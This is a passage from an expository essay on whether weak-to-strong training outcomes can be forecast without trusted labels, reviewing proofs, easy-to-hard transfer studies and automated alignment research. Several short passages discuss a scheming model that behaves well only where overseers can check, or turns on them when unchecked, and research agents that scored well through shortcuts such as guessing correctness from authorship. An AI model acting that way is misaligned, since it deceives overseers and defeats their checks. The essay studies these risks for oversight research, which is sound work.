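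It is hard to know which respects those are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of Wen and colleagues' project with AI agents, describes training methods that the agents developed on chat data. The researchers tried the best two on new subjects. One had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. These were training methods and not forecasts, but anyone who had predicted from the chat and mathematics results that both would help with coding would have been wrong about one. The researchers discovered the failure only because the coding tasks had labels.

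Results from other tasks still provide some evidence, but success on two subjects is weak evidence about a third subject. Moving from easy tasks to hard ones adds another way for the forecast to fail.

### Labels that fall short of an answer

Measuring error doesn't always require someone to know the correct answer. Leike suggests taking a model's response of unknown quality and adding a flaw to it. The altered version is very likely worse, which gives the overseer a fairly reliable label for which of the two is better. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), specialists who can't solve a problem help by ruling out answers within their own field. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts peer prediction, a scoring method from game theory that works without correct answers.

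Each of these replaces some labels with an assumption, such as that the planted flaws resemble the ones models naturally produce. A weaker form of the premise still holds: measuring error requires either trusted labels or a trusted link between error and something else the overseer can observe.

### Hard tasks that have answers

The weakest premise is that overseers have no trusted labels on target tasks, if that means any task beyond human ability must lack them. Mathematics is the clearest counterexample. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace, proving that the answer is no.

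Experts had been an unreliable source of labels for this question. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes. A gap came to light within days, and they withdrew the paper. In 2023, Per Enflo, who had helped settle a more general version of the problem in the 1980s, also posted a claimed proof that the answer was yes. An overseer who trusted either announcement as a label would have marked the correct answer wrong.

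Claude's proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Two outside checkers accepted the main theorems. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out, no machine checks that the formal statement means the same as the paper's. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the group Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof, ran it through three independent checkers, and expanded the definitions to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. People still had to compare the statements, but reading a statement is much easier than following a proof that depends on 55,855 formal items.

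Checkers can also have faults. Trail of Bits, a security company, showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Lean would accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Lean's definition of one text operation disagreed with the compiled code that carried it out, and that contradiction was enough to prove anything. Lean's developers finished fixing the bug five days after the report. The fake proof was also detectable, because Lean's list of the axioms it used included an extra one that assumes the compiler is correct. Go Check Yourself found only the three standard axioms in Claude's proof. Checking the checker does lead to a regress, but a short one, because each further check concerns something small enough for people to inspect.

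Some answers are quick to check even though they took decades to find. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that dates from 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the counterexample was announced on a Sunday afternoon and verified by the next morning.

Other tasks get their labels later. Running a program shows whether it works, and a prediction about next year's inflation can be checked when the figures come out. An overseer could record a forecast of the student's error, train the student, and compare the forecast with the actual error once the outcomes are known. This works if the outcomes arrive soon enough for the result to apply to models still in use, and if mistakes in the meantime are tolerable.

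Ansh, writing on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the areas people can evaluate may not be systematically easier than those they can't. Designing secure cryptography could be as hard as alignment research, and people may be better at judging it mainly because they have put more work into it. Overseers could therefore choose a hard area where answers can be checked, train a student without those answers, and use them only for scoring. They could do this with the same models they intend to deploy.

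Hard tasks with checkable answers would test a forecast much better than easy tasks with small models. But forecasters would still need to extrapolate, because overseers rarely need weak-to-strong training for tasks that have a good checker. They can usually train on the checker's verdicts instead, as in the reinforcement learning on mathematics that Duan studied.

### Judgements without a checker

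Even in mathematics, a proof checker establishes only whether a theorem follows from its axioms. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 719 papers with solutions to at least 372 open problems. According to Infobae's *El avance matemático de la IA empuja a la ciencia* (2026), mathematicians say that the papers contain no surprising ideas and open no new lines of research. A checker could approve every theorem in the papers, and we still wouldn't know whether that criticism is fair. An overseer who wanted a student model to judge research quality would need labels for research quality.

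Leike thinks alignment research has the same problem, because there are often no trusted labels for whether a piece of it is good or even correct. He says people usually measure progress by observing outcomes or paying experts for better labels. He expects both methods to stop working, because some outcomes, such as an AI agent harming someone, are unacceptable as tests, and because eventually no expert will be good enough. Intent is also hard to label, because an honest model and a model waiting for an opportunity to deceive could behave identically until the opportunity comes.

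Tasks without trusted labels may also differ systematically from tasks that have them. In January 2026 Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his colleagues had made little progress on overseeing hard, fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they have labels don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had little to add. If this is right, the labeled fuzzy tasks lacked the property that the researchers wanted to study. A forecast could be accurate on those tasks and still fail on fuzzy tasks that do require reasoning.

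He is still fairly optimistic. He expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a roughly human-level AI researcher, and he says decisions about research taste take up only a small part of his team's time. If he is right, less work would depend on unlabelled judgements, but the forecast would still be unchecked on those judgements.

### The leap of faith

Soon after the original weak-to-strong paper came out, Leike wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that applying the method to tasks people can't evaluate involves, to some extent, a "leap of faith on generalization." He dislikes taking that leap because a superhuman model would probably understand when its overseers can't check its work, and that would be a natural point for it to turn on them. Ansh has a similar worry about testing in areas people can check, since a scheming model could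 recognise those areas and behave well only there.

Leike suggests that the leap could be shortened with evidence about how the method performs in other settings, and by checking rare cases on the target task itself with evaluation procedures too expensive for regular use. He also suggests ways to avoid depending on the leap. Developers could train their main model through scalable oversight, in which people judge its work with help from AI assistants, and use a separate model trained by weak-to-strong methods only to look for problems. Errors in the second model would then cause missed warnings and false alarms but would not shape the main model's behaviour. Developers could also examine a model's internal workings and test whether its claims are consistent with one another.

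The few checks that overseers can make on hard tasks are probably worth more than their number suggests, if overseers choose the cases at random after the student has answered. Leike noted in the AXRP interview that people can't look at everything a model does but can give each item a small, independent chance of inspection. The inspected items are then a fair sample of the rest, and the student can't behave well only on those items, because nobody has picked them when it answers. Overseers could also use the sample to test a forecast, by comparing the predicted error with the error they measure. Even a large amount of evidence from other tasks lacks this protection against selective good behaviour.

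This depends on overseers being able to check any item they might draw, given enough resources. They may be unable to check whether a research programme will be safe over several decades by the time a decision is due, and would then have to rely on evidence from other tasks.

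## What can unlabelled data not determine?

Li and Cai prove that unlimited unlabelled data for the target task may not be enough to tell whether a student is better than its weak supervisor. This is true even if an overseer records the supervisor's answer to every input, trains as many students as they like on those answers, and compares all the predictions. The proof is the most precise version of the circularity argument because it identifies the missing information and shows that this information can change the decision.

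### Inherited and filtered error

As before, error is the average squared difference from the correct answer. For each input, the function f gives the correct answer, g gives the weak supervisor's answer and s gives the student's prediction, all as numbers. The notation ||a||² means the average of a² over all inputs, and ⟨a, b⟩ means the average of a times b.

The student fits a linear function of fixed representations. In Li and Cai's main case, it learns the function closest to its labels among those it can express. Any function then splits into a part that the student can express and a remainder that it can't, and the average product of the two parts is zero.

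The supervisor's mistakes, g − f, split in this way too. The student reproduces the part it can express, which is the inherited error, and drops the rest, which is the filtered error. The correct answers may also have a part that the student can't express, which it loses however good its labels are. The mean square of that lost part is the ceiling model's error. Putting these together:

- supervisor's error = inherited error + filtered error
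- student's error = inherited error + ceiling model's error
- gain = filtered error − ceiling model's error

A student improves on its supervisor when the supervisor's mistakes it doesn't reproduce are larger than the part of the truth it doesn't reproduce. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 6 if the student can reproduce the larger part of their mistakes, and 3 if it can't.

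A penalty on large weights complicates this, because it shrinks the student's predictions. Suppose the correct answer is always 1 and the penalty makes the student's answers half as large as its supervisor's. A student trained by a supervisor that is always correct then answers 0.5, while a student trained by one that wrongly answers 2 gives the correct answer.

### The gain identity

The overseer can't compute the filtered error or the ceiling model's error, since both depend on f. But we can rewrite the gain to separate what they can compute from what they can't. By definition,

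gain = ||g − f||² − ||s − f||²

Expanding the squares gives ||f||² twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. This leaves

gain = ||g||² − ||s||² − 2⟨f, q⟩, where q = g − s

Here q is the part of its labels that the student did not learn. The first two terms involve only the models' predictions, so the overseer can compute them from unlabelled inputs. The last term is twice the average product of the correct answers and q, and unlabelled inputs don't determine it.

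For a student without a weight penalty, ||g||² − ||s||² equals the misfit, ||q||², so the gain is the misfit minus 2⟨f, q⟩. Misfit measures how much of the supervisor's answers the student discarded, and ⟨f, q⟩ measures how much the discarded part agreed with the truth. If it agreed strongly, the student discarded useful information and the gain can be negative. The earlier result that misfit predicts the gain applies when the student can express the correct answers exactly, which makes ⟨f, q⟩ zero.

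### Two worlds with the same data

The gains of −1 and 3 mentioned earlier come from Li and Cai's main example, whose inputs have three properties, u, z and v. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The supervisor answers 2u + z + v. The student can express any combination of u and z but can't use v, so it learns 2u + z and leaves q = v.

The correct answer is u/2 + v in world A and −(u/2 + v) in world B. The table lists the four kinds of input with u = +1. Reversing all the signs gives the other four, which have the same squared errors.

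| z | v | Supervisor | Student | Correct answer in world A | Correct answer in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In world A, the supervisor misses by 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The squares average 3.25. The student misses by 1.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 1.5, for an average of 4.25. The same calculation for world B completes the comparison:

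| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| ⟨f, q⟩ | 1 | −1 |
| Ceiling model's error | 1 | 1 |

The identity gives the same gains, 1 − 2 = −1 in world A and 1 + 2 = 3 in world B. Dropping v hurts the student in world A, where v is part of the truth and the supervisor uses it correctly, but helps in world B, where the supervisor has v backwards.

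The overseer can observe only the inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's predictions, and these are identical in the two worlds. Collecting more inputs or training more students does not help distinguish the worlds, because the correct answers do not affect any of these observations.

Therefore, no label-free rule can reliably predict the sign of the gain here. Suppose a rule predicts a positive gain with probability p, which may be 0 or 1. Since the data are the same in both worlds, p is too. The rule is wrong with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B. These add up to 1, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, and no rule has a lower worst-case error rate than a coin flip.

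That applies to the worse of the two worlds and doesn't imply that forecasts are wrong half the time in practice. An overseer with good reason to think world B is more likely should predict a positive gain, but that reason can't come from the unlabelled data.

An overseer can sometimes choose reasonably well without knowing the gain. Li and Cai include a second supervisor, whose labels are −2u + z − v and which has the opposite gains, 3 in world A and −1 in world B. Averaging the two supervisors' labels gives z, and a student trained on z has an error of 2.25 in both worlds. The best possible weighting would reduce the error by 0.25, to 2, but choosing it requires knowing which world is real. The student trained on the average still has a lower error than the better of the two supervisors.

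### Supervisors trained on correct answers

The supervisor in this example is not a convincing stand-in for a real one. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.25 in both worlds, which is lower than the error of the supervisor, the student or the average of the two supervisors. Someone could reasonably object that real supervisors learn from correct answers on some tasks, which should rule out such strange cases.

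Li and Cai's second example answers most of this objection, because its supervisors are weak even though nothing went wrong in their training. The correct answer is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. One supervisor can use only u and answers u, and the other can use only v and answers v. Each has learned the best possible fit to the correct answers from its input. Both have an error of 5, compared with 6 for always answering zero.

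The student's representation contains one pattern, u − v + 2z, so the student can output only multiples of that pattern. When trained on the first supervisor's labels, it learns (u − v + 2z)/6.

| | Correct answer is u + v + 2z | Correct answer is u + v − 2z |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor's error | 5 | 5 |
| Its student's error | 4.83 | 7.5 |
| Gain | 0.17 | −2.5 |
| Ceiling model's error | 3.33 | 3.33 |

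The student's pretrained representation ties u to z, so when the student learns to produce u, it also produces some z, which the supervisor never uses. People hope for this kind of contribution from a strong student because it goes beyond the labels. For the same reason, the labels contain no evidence about whether it is correct.

The supervisor's error, the ceiling model's error and the average squared correct answer are each the same in both cases, so knowing all three would not help the overseer predict the sign of the gain. An overseer who has carefully measured how good the supervisor is may still not know whether to train a student on its labels.

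### The missing information is small

A task with a million inputs has a million unknown answers, but the gain for one supervisor and one student depends on them only through a single average, ⟨f, q⟩. An overseer who knew this average could calculate the gain exactly without knowing much else about f. Because it is an average, the overseer could estimate it from trusted labels on a random sample of inputs.

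With several supervisors, the overseer needs at most one such average per supervisor to know the gain from each supervisor and from every weighted mixture of them. To rank the students, the overseer needs different averages, those of the correct answers multiplied by the difference between two students' predictions. For students without a weight penalty, the two sets of averages depend on separate parts of f, so the overseer can't calculate one set from the other.

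Changing the correct answer in the first example from u/2 + v to u/2 − v shows the separation. The two students' errors stay at 4.25 and 8.25, but the first supervisor's error rises from 3.25 to 7.25, so its gain changes from −1 to 3.

### Accuracy under distribution shift

The underlying problem predates weak-to-strong training. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked when labelled data from an old population and unlabelled data from a new one are enough to predict a classifier's accuracy on the new population. They proved that if the classifier could be any classifier, its accuracy can be determined only when the data and the assumptions allow just one relationship between inputs and labels in the new population.

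To prove this, suppose two relationships both fit the available data. Wherever they differ, a classifier can choose a label that the second relationship makes more likely than the first does. This classifier makes more errors if the first relationship is true than if the second is, and the data can't show which is true.

The ambiguity can arise in ordinary settings, as a made-up medical example shows. A classifier diagnoses an illness whenever a patient has a fever. In the labelled data, half the patients are ill, and fever occurs in 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. So 35% of patients have a fever, and the classifier is wrong 25% of the time. At a new hospital, 50% of patients have a fever.

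- Perhaps a fever means what it did before, so a patient with a fever is as likely to be ill as in the old data. The classifier's error then falls to 22.5%.
- Perhaps more patients are ill, and the illness causes fever as often as before. In that case 80% of patients are ill and the error rises to 34%.

Statisticians call the first situation covariate shift and the second label shift. Garg and colleagues use these two shifts to illustrate that a method that gives correct estimates under one assumption can be wrong under the other, even with perfect knowledge of the old population and the new inputs.

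Garg and colleagues' theorem implies that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor. This is consistent with Li and Cai's finding that only a few averages are missing, because the theorem concerns methods that have to work for every classifier, whereas Li and Cai consider a given supervisor and student. Many different sets of correct answers produce the same gain for one pair of models, and the overseer doesn't need to distinguish between those sets.

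### Why forecasts can still match results

Garg and colleagues then proposed their own label-free forecast, which worked well on many datasets. Their method uses labelled data from the old population to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of answers below it equals the classifier's error rate. The predicted error for the new population is the share of its answers that fall below the same threshold. For natural changes in ImageNet photographs, the predictions were off by 0.8 percentage points on average.

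The method relies on confidence relating similarly to correctness in both populations, and some changes break this relationship. On one image dataset of living things, the average miss was 4.2 points when the new images showed the same subtypes as the training images, and 11.4 points when they showed new subtypes of the same classes. Misses were also larger for new subtypes on the other three datasets built for this comparison.

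Deng and Zheng (2020) found a similar pattern in an earlier study, *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* They made thousands of altered test sets from labelled images by changing backgrounds, rotating objects and adjusting colours. The further an altered set was from the training data, the lower a classifier's accuracy on it, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. They then fitted a line to this relationship for handwritten digits and used it to predict accuracy on two real datasets. The prediction was 26.3% for photographed house numbers, close to the actual 25.5%, but 50.1% for USPS, another set of digits, where actual accuracy was 64.1%.

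Deng and Zheng made their test sets by altering images and keeping the original labels, since a rotated 7, for example, is still a 7. This limited how the relationship between images and labels could change. The correlation they found is real, but they showed it only for the changes they chose to make.

The correlations that Xue and colleagues found are compatible with the impossibility results for the same reason. Li and Cai prove that any label-free forecast of the gain would fail for some sets of correct answers, but Xue and colleagues found that the correct answers in eight datasets did not make their forecast of which supervisors produce better students fail. Ranking students is also a separate problem from predicting gains, as the reversal of v showed.

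Someone could ask whether a product review is positive or whether it mentions late delivery. With the same settings, the label-free norm would rank the supervisors in the same order for both questions, even if a different supervisor were best for each. Xue and colleagues tested the first kind of question. Their experiments had 200 weak supervisors but only eight sets of correct answers, which is a small sample for judging how often a set of answers would make the forecast wrong.

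Ordinary tasks may be favourable, since people tend to build datasets around questions they find meaningful, and pretrained models probably represent those questions better than arbitrary ones. But Li and Cai's simulations suggest that the pattern of errors matters a lot. The rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when they spread the supervisors' errors evenly in all directions, but fell to 0.34 when they gave the errors more structure.

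### How far the result extends

Li and Cai's theory covers training an output layer on frozen representations, and a few related methods. It excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole model, except where a linear approximation is accurate, and cases where developers adjust the training settings for each new set of labels. These restrictions affect both the split into inherited and filtered error and predictions of what happens when an overseer mixes supervisors.

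They matter much less for the gain identity, which is only algebra on two sets of predictions and so holds for any supervisor and any trained student. Using a more realistic student would still leave ⟨f, q⟩ unobservable.

Li and Cai also extend their identities to classification, for models that output class probabilities and are scored by squared error. They leave open whether the identities extend to other standard scoring rules. For yes-or-no answers, we can code yes as +1 and no as −1. Then ||g||² and ||s||² both equal 1, so the observable part of the identity is zero and the gain depends entirely on the missing average.

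The rate at which the supervisor and the student disagree limits the size of the student's gain in accuracy, but doesn't determine whether it is positive or negative. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 20% of questions, the student's gain could be anything from −20 to +20 percentage points, depending on how often each is right in those cases.

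The largest gap is that Li and Cai's result doesn't establish how often real tasks resemble world A. All their experiments use synthetic data, and an impossibility proof needs only one pair of worlds, however unusual. The mostly positive gains in published language-model experiments suggest that when students and their weak supervisors disagree, the students are usually right more often, at least on tasks with labels. Researchers could test this by computing ⟨f, q⟩ for many pairs of models on labelled datasets and checking whether it varies more between tasks or between models. If it hardly varied between very different tasks, an overseer would have more reason to assume a similar value on the target task.

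## Does a forecast that holds on easier tasks hold on harder ones?

An overseer who tests a forecast on easier tasks and then uses it on a harder one assumes that the forecast will stay accurate. This is easily confused with the assumption that a training method will work on hard tasks if it works on easy ones. Most of the published evidence is about training methods.

Either assumption can hold without the other. Suppose three students each score 10 points above their supervisors on both easy and hard questions. Their scores are 90%, 85% and 80% on the easy questions and 60%, 65% and 70% on the hard ones. The training method works equally well on both sets, but a forecast that ranks the students correctly on the easy questions and keeps the same order for the hard ones gets the hard ranking exactly backwards. Conversely, the training can fail on hard questions while a good forecast predicts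 the failure.

The evidence about training methods matters more for some forecasts than for others. The simplest forecast assumes that a student that recovered 80% of the gap on easy questions will also recover 80% on hard ones. That is accurate only if the method's effect stays the same as difficulty rises, so every study that finds a change counts against it. Xue and colleagues' norm might pick up the change, because an overseer can recompute it from the hard task's unlabelled inputs. But the norm's relationship to the student's error would have to stay the same as difficulty rises, and their experiments did not sort questions by difficulty to test this.

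Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that training a model on easier tasks and then relying on it for harder ones requires predicting how it will generalize, because nobody can evaluate its performance on the hard task directly. Developers who take this approach therefore need a forecast, even if they never write it down.

### Early results on easy training data

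The first large studies were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models correct answers to easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They compared the result with what the same models achieved after seeing correct answers to hard questions. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the available improvement. (Unlike PGR, this measure starts from the strong model's own accuracy without examples.)

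Hase and colleagues found that on school science, university science, arithmetic and trivia questions, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the accuracy gain from hard examples. Ten examples in the prompt were often enough, which suggests they brought out knowledge the model already had. The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gain and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues acknowledged that they could only measure recovery where people had already labelled the hard questions reliably, and that their findings might not extend to problems such as unsolved scientific questions.

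In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to a forecast. They trained reward models, which score how good a solution is, on competition mathematics problems from difficulty levels 1 to 3 out of 5, then used the scores to improve other models' answers at all five levels. A reward model that works on levels 4 and 5 is predicting which solutions are correct on problems harder than any it was trained on.

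Their best small model improved from 28.8% to 34.0% on a 500-problem test after reinforcement learning with these scores. The percentages for each difficulty level imply that the test had 238 easier problems and 262 harder ones. The model went from 105 to 128 correct on the easier problems, but only from 39 to 42 on the harder ones. With a different set of training solutions, it went from 67 to 108 on the easier problems and from 32 to 39 on the harder ones. So most of the improvement was on the easier problems, the kind for which the researchers had used labels. When the model practised on problems from all levels, one training algorithm reduced the number of harder problems it solved from 39 to 28.

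When the reward models only had to choose among many sampled solutions, they did better, and their advantage over a majority vote was larger on harder problems. But Sun and colleagues decided when to stop reinforcement learning by measuring accuracy on validation problems from all five levels, which an overseer without labels for the harder levels couldn't do.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Splitting questions into "easy" and "hard" hides how quickly the benefit fades. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured this with a much finer scale. They collected the public test results of thousands of language models on six datasets, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each dataset. They then estimated the difficulty of every question with the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

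probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the difficulty is 2 units higher, the chance falls to 12%. The abilities and difficulties are the values that together best fit all the results. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset by difficulty, divided it into ten equal bins, fine-tuned a model on the correct answers in one bin, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

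Training helped most on neighbouring bins, and the benefit weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. For example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions, improved on nearby bins but did much worse from about the middle of the scale upwards. At large gaps, some models were less accurate than before fine-tuning. Training on the hardest questions could also reduce accuracy on easy ones.

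The results varied by dataset and model. Training on one bin of grade-school science questions made almost no difference to performance on any other bin. On arithmetic word problems, Qwen models showed moderate transfer but Llama models showed almost none. A forecast fitted to one family would therefore have been wrong about the other, even on the same questions.

Some of this weakness probably comes from the training method. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and they applied it to models already trained to follow instructions. Such models have less untapped ability for fine-tuning to bring out, and more existing ability that it can damage. The bins were also small, with about 117 science questions or 76 mystery-story questions each. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training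 on easy planning problems improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies distillation in which a teacher model gives feedback on the student's own attempts. Students that practised on grade-school arithmetic scored within two points of those that practised on very hard mathematics, though a mixture of difficulties generally worked better than either.

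An overseer can't assume that training on easy tasks will or won't transfer to hard ones. That depends on the method, the model and the size of the gap in difficulty, so a forecast would have to account for all three.

Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and question length. Most of the correlations were weak, between −0.3 and 0.3. The strongest was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics dataset, but on MMLU-Pro longer answers went with slightly easier questions. One third-grade question was about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. It fell in the hardest bin, and two models with over 70 billion parameters got it wrong.

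Target tasks are hard for people to judge, but that may not indicate how hard they are for the student. A task that people can't label might be no harder for the student than the tasks on which researchers tested the forecast, in which case the forecast could still hold. But the Rasch calculation depends on knowing which answers were correct, so an overseer without trusted labels can't use it to place the target task on the difficulty scale.

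### When another feature competes with the truth

A target task can differ from the tests in more than difficulty. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that standard test datasets are unrealistically convenient in three other ways. True and false examples are balanced, the model can answer every question, and nothing stands out to the model more than whether a statement is true. They built datasets without these conveniences and tested two kinds of method on them: those that learn from labelled easy tasks, and unsupervised elicitation, which uses no labels.

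Many of the methods were linear probes, which score how likely a statement is to be true by computing a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. The easy-to-hard probe learned its weights from simple labelled statements about which of two things is larger. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised probe, uses weights chosen to give confident and opposite scores to a statement marked true and the same statement marked false. Other methods prompted the model directly, with or without examples it had labelled itself.

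Methods can pick up a feature that stands out more than truth. Each arithmetic problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense, probably because the models represent these features less prominently. When the researchers asked the models whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions were some of the probes that combined many directions in the model's activations.

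**Unbalanced training examples.** Canavan and colleagues next tested whether the methods could tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which was not trained on these sequences, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance did not always hurt CCS, which did as well or better on arithmetic when every training solution was wrong, but worse when every solution was right.

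Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores only to the arithmetic and intermediate scores to the value judgements, so nearly 100% of the variation in its scores would come from the arithmetic. For a method that treats both kinds of statement alike, this share would be 50%. In their tests, the share was below 60% for every method that lacked labels for these questions, including some that were good at the arithmetic.

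Combining several probes, or combining easy labels with unsupervised training, helped in some of these tests but not reliably.

The methods did this badly even though some of them had help from labels. Canavan and colleagues took the activations from whichever layer of the model gave CCS its best performance on the original arithmetic data. Unsupervised training also doesn't determine which end of a probe's scale means "true", so they chose the direction with the higher AUROC. This choice matters because a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 in one direction has 0.25 in the other. An overseer without labels would have to choose both the layer and the direction some other way.

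Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, but weak-to-strong forecasts are open to the same problem. The correct answer and the answer that experts endorse might agree on 98% of easy questions but only 80% of hard ones. A student that has learned to predict what experts endorse would then have an error of 2% on the easy questions and 20% on the hard ones. The label-free norm has the same value whichever of the two answers is correct, so the overseer can't use it to detect that they agree less often. Shin and colleagues' overlap density has a related weakness. It relies on a model being less confident where it lacks knowledge, but on the value judgements, confidence did not fall as it should.

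Canavan and colleagues call such failures silent because a method can stop working on an unlabeled task without anyone noticing until something goes wrong.

### Students that fall behind their supervisors

Weak-to-strong training can also fail on familiar questions when the inputs change. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs, had it label corrupted photographs, and trained a student on those labels. They did this for each of 19 kinds of corruption, and in 11 of them the student was less accurate than its supervisor. On uncorrupted photographs, the student was more accurate.

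Predicting a gain every time, based only on the uncorrupted results, would have been right in at most 8 of the 19 cases. A fair test of a forecast needs cases with negative gains, and these results include them. The correct labels are known because each corrupted photograph is a copy of a labelled one. Researchers could compute a forecast from the corrupted photographs alone and check whether it separates the 11 failures from the other 8 cases.

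Jeon and colleagues also found that weak supervisors that were about equally accurate on familiar data differed much more on unfamiliar data, so choosing the right one became more important. In their training method, the strong model learns how much weight to give each supervisor. In most cases it gave the most weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, without access to the correct labels. This isn't a forecast, because the weights only exist once the strong model is training. But it suggests that unlabelled data from a changed task can contain useful information about which supervisor to trust.

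### Methods found by automated researchers

Anthropic's two projects with AI research agents tested transfer across subjects, difficulty levels and model sizes. In the April 2026 project by Wen and colleagues, nine agents spent five days and about $18,000 to reach the PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion.

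Treated as a forecast for other subjects, that result was very accurate for mathematics (0.94) and far too high for coding (0.47). The second method, which failed on coding, depended heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much less accurate on coding.

The trial on a production-scale model failed for a similar reason. The method relied on the large model clearly preferring one of two answers, and its preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels. (Anthropic describes this as a trial of the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used a different one, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tried on a production-scale model.) An overseer could have detected the weak preferences without labels, since their strength is visible in the model's outputs. A forecast is more useful on a new task if researchers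 know what conditions the training method depends on and can check that they still hold.

Some agents found methods that relied on shortcuts, and these methods also scored well on harder test questions. In coding, the training questions were easy to medium, and the second test set ran from medium-hard to very hard. In mathematics, the second test set came from a well-known competition. One shortcut was to recognise which model had written a piece of code and guess from that whether the code was correct. Such shortcuts still worked on the second test sets because the harder questions contained the same patterns. A forecast could also pass a test on harder questions only because they share patterns with the easier ones, if all the questions came from one source.

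Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported much better transfer in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each behaviour, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another hidden. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used.

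In a separate trial, an agent created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The safety score came from the same kind of automated audit that the agent had been optimising for, so it is weaker evidence of transfer than the hidden benchmarks.

This is progress over the April results, but it addresses a somewhat different question because there was no weak supervisor and the agents worked on failures that existing benchmarks can measure. A hidden benchmark for deception is a new test of a familiar problem, but not necessarily a harder test. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

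They also found that methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalize. The same may well be true of forecasts. Researchers should have a better chance of finding settings that work elsewhere if they tune a forecast on several quite different datasets instead of one.

### Evidence about forecasts themselves

The closest direct evidence comes from transferability estimation, older research on forecasting which of several pretrained models will perform best on a new dataset after fine-tuning. These forecasts usually have more information than a weak-to-strong forecast because they can use labels from the new dataset.

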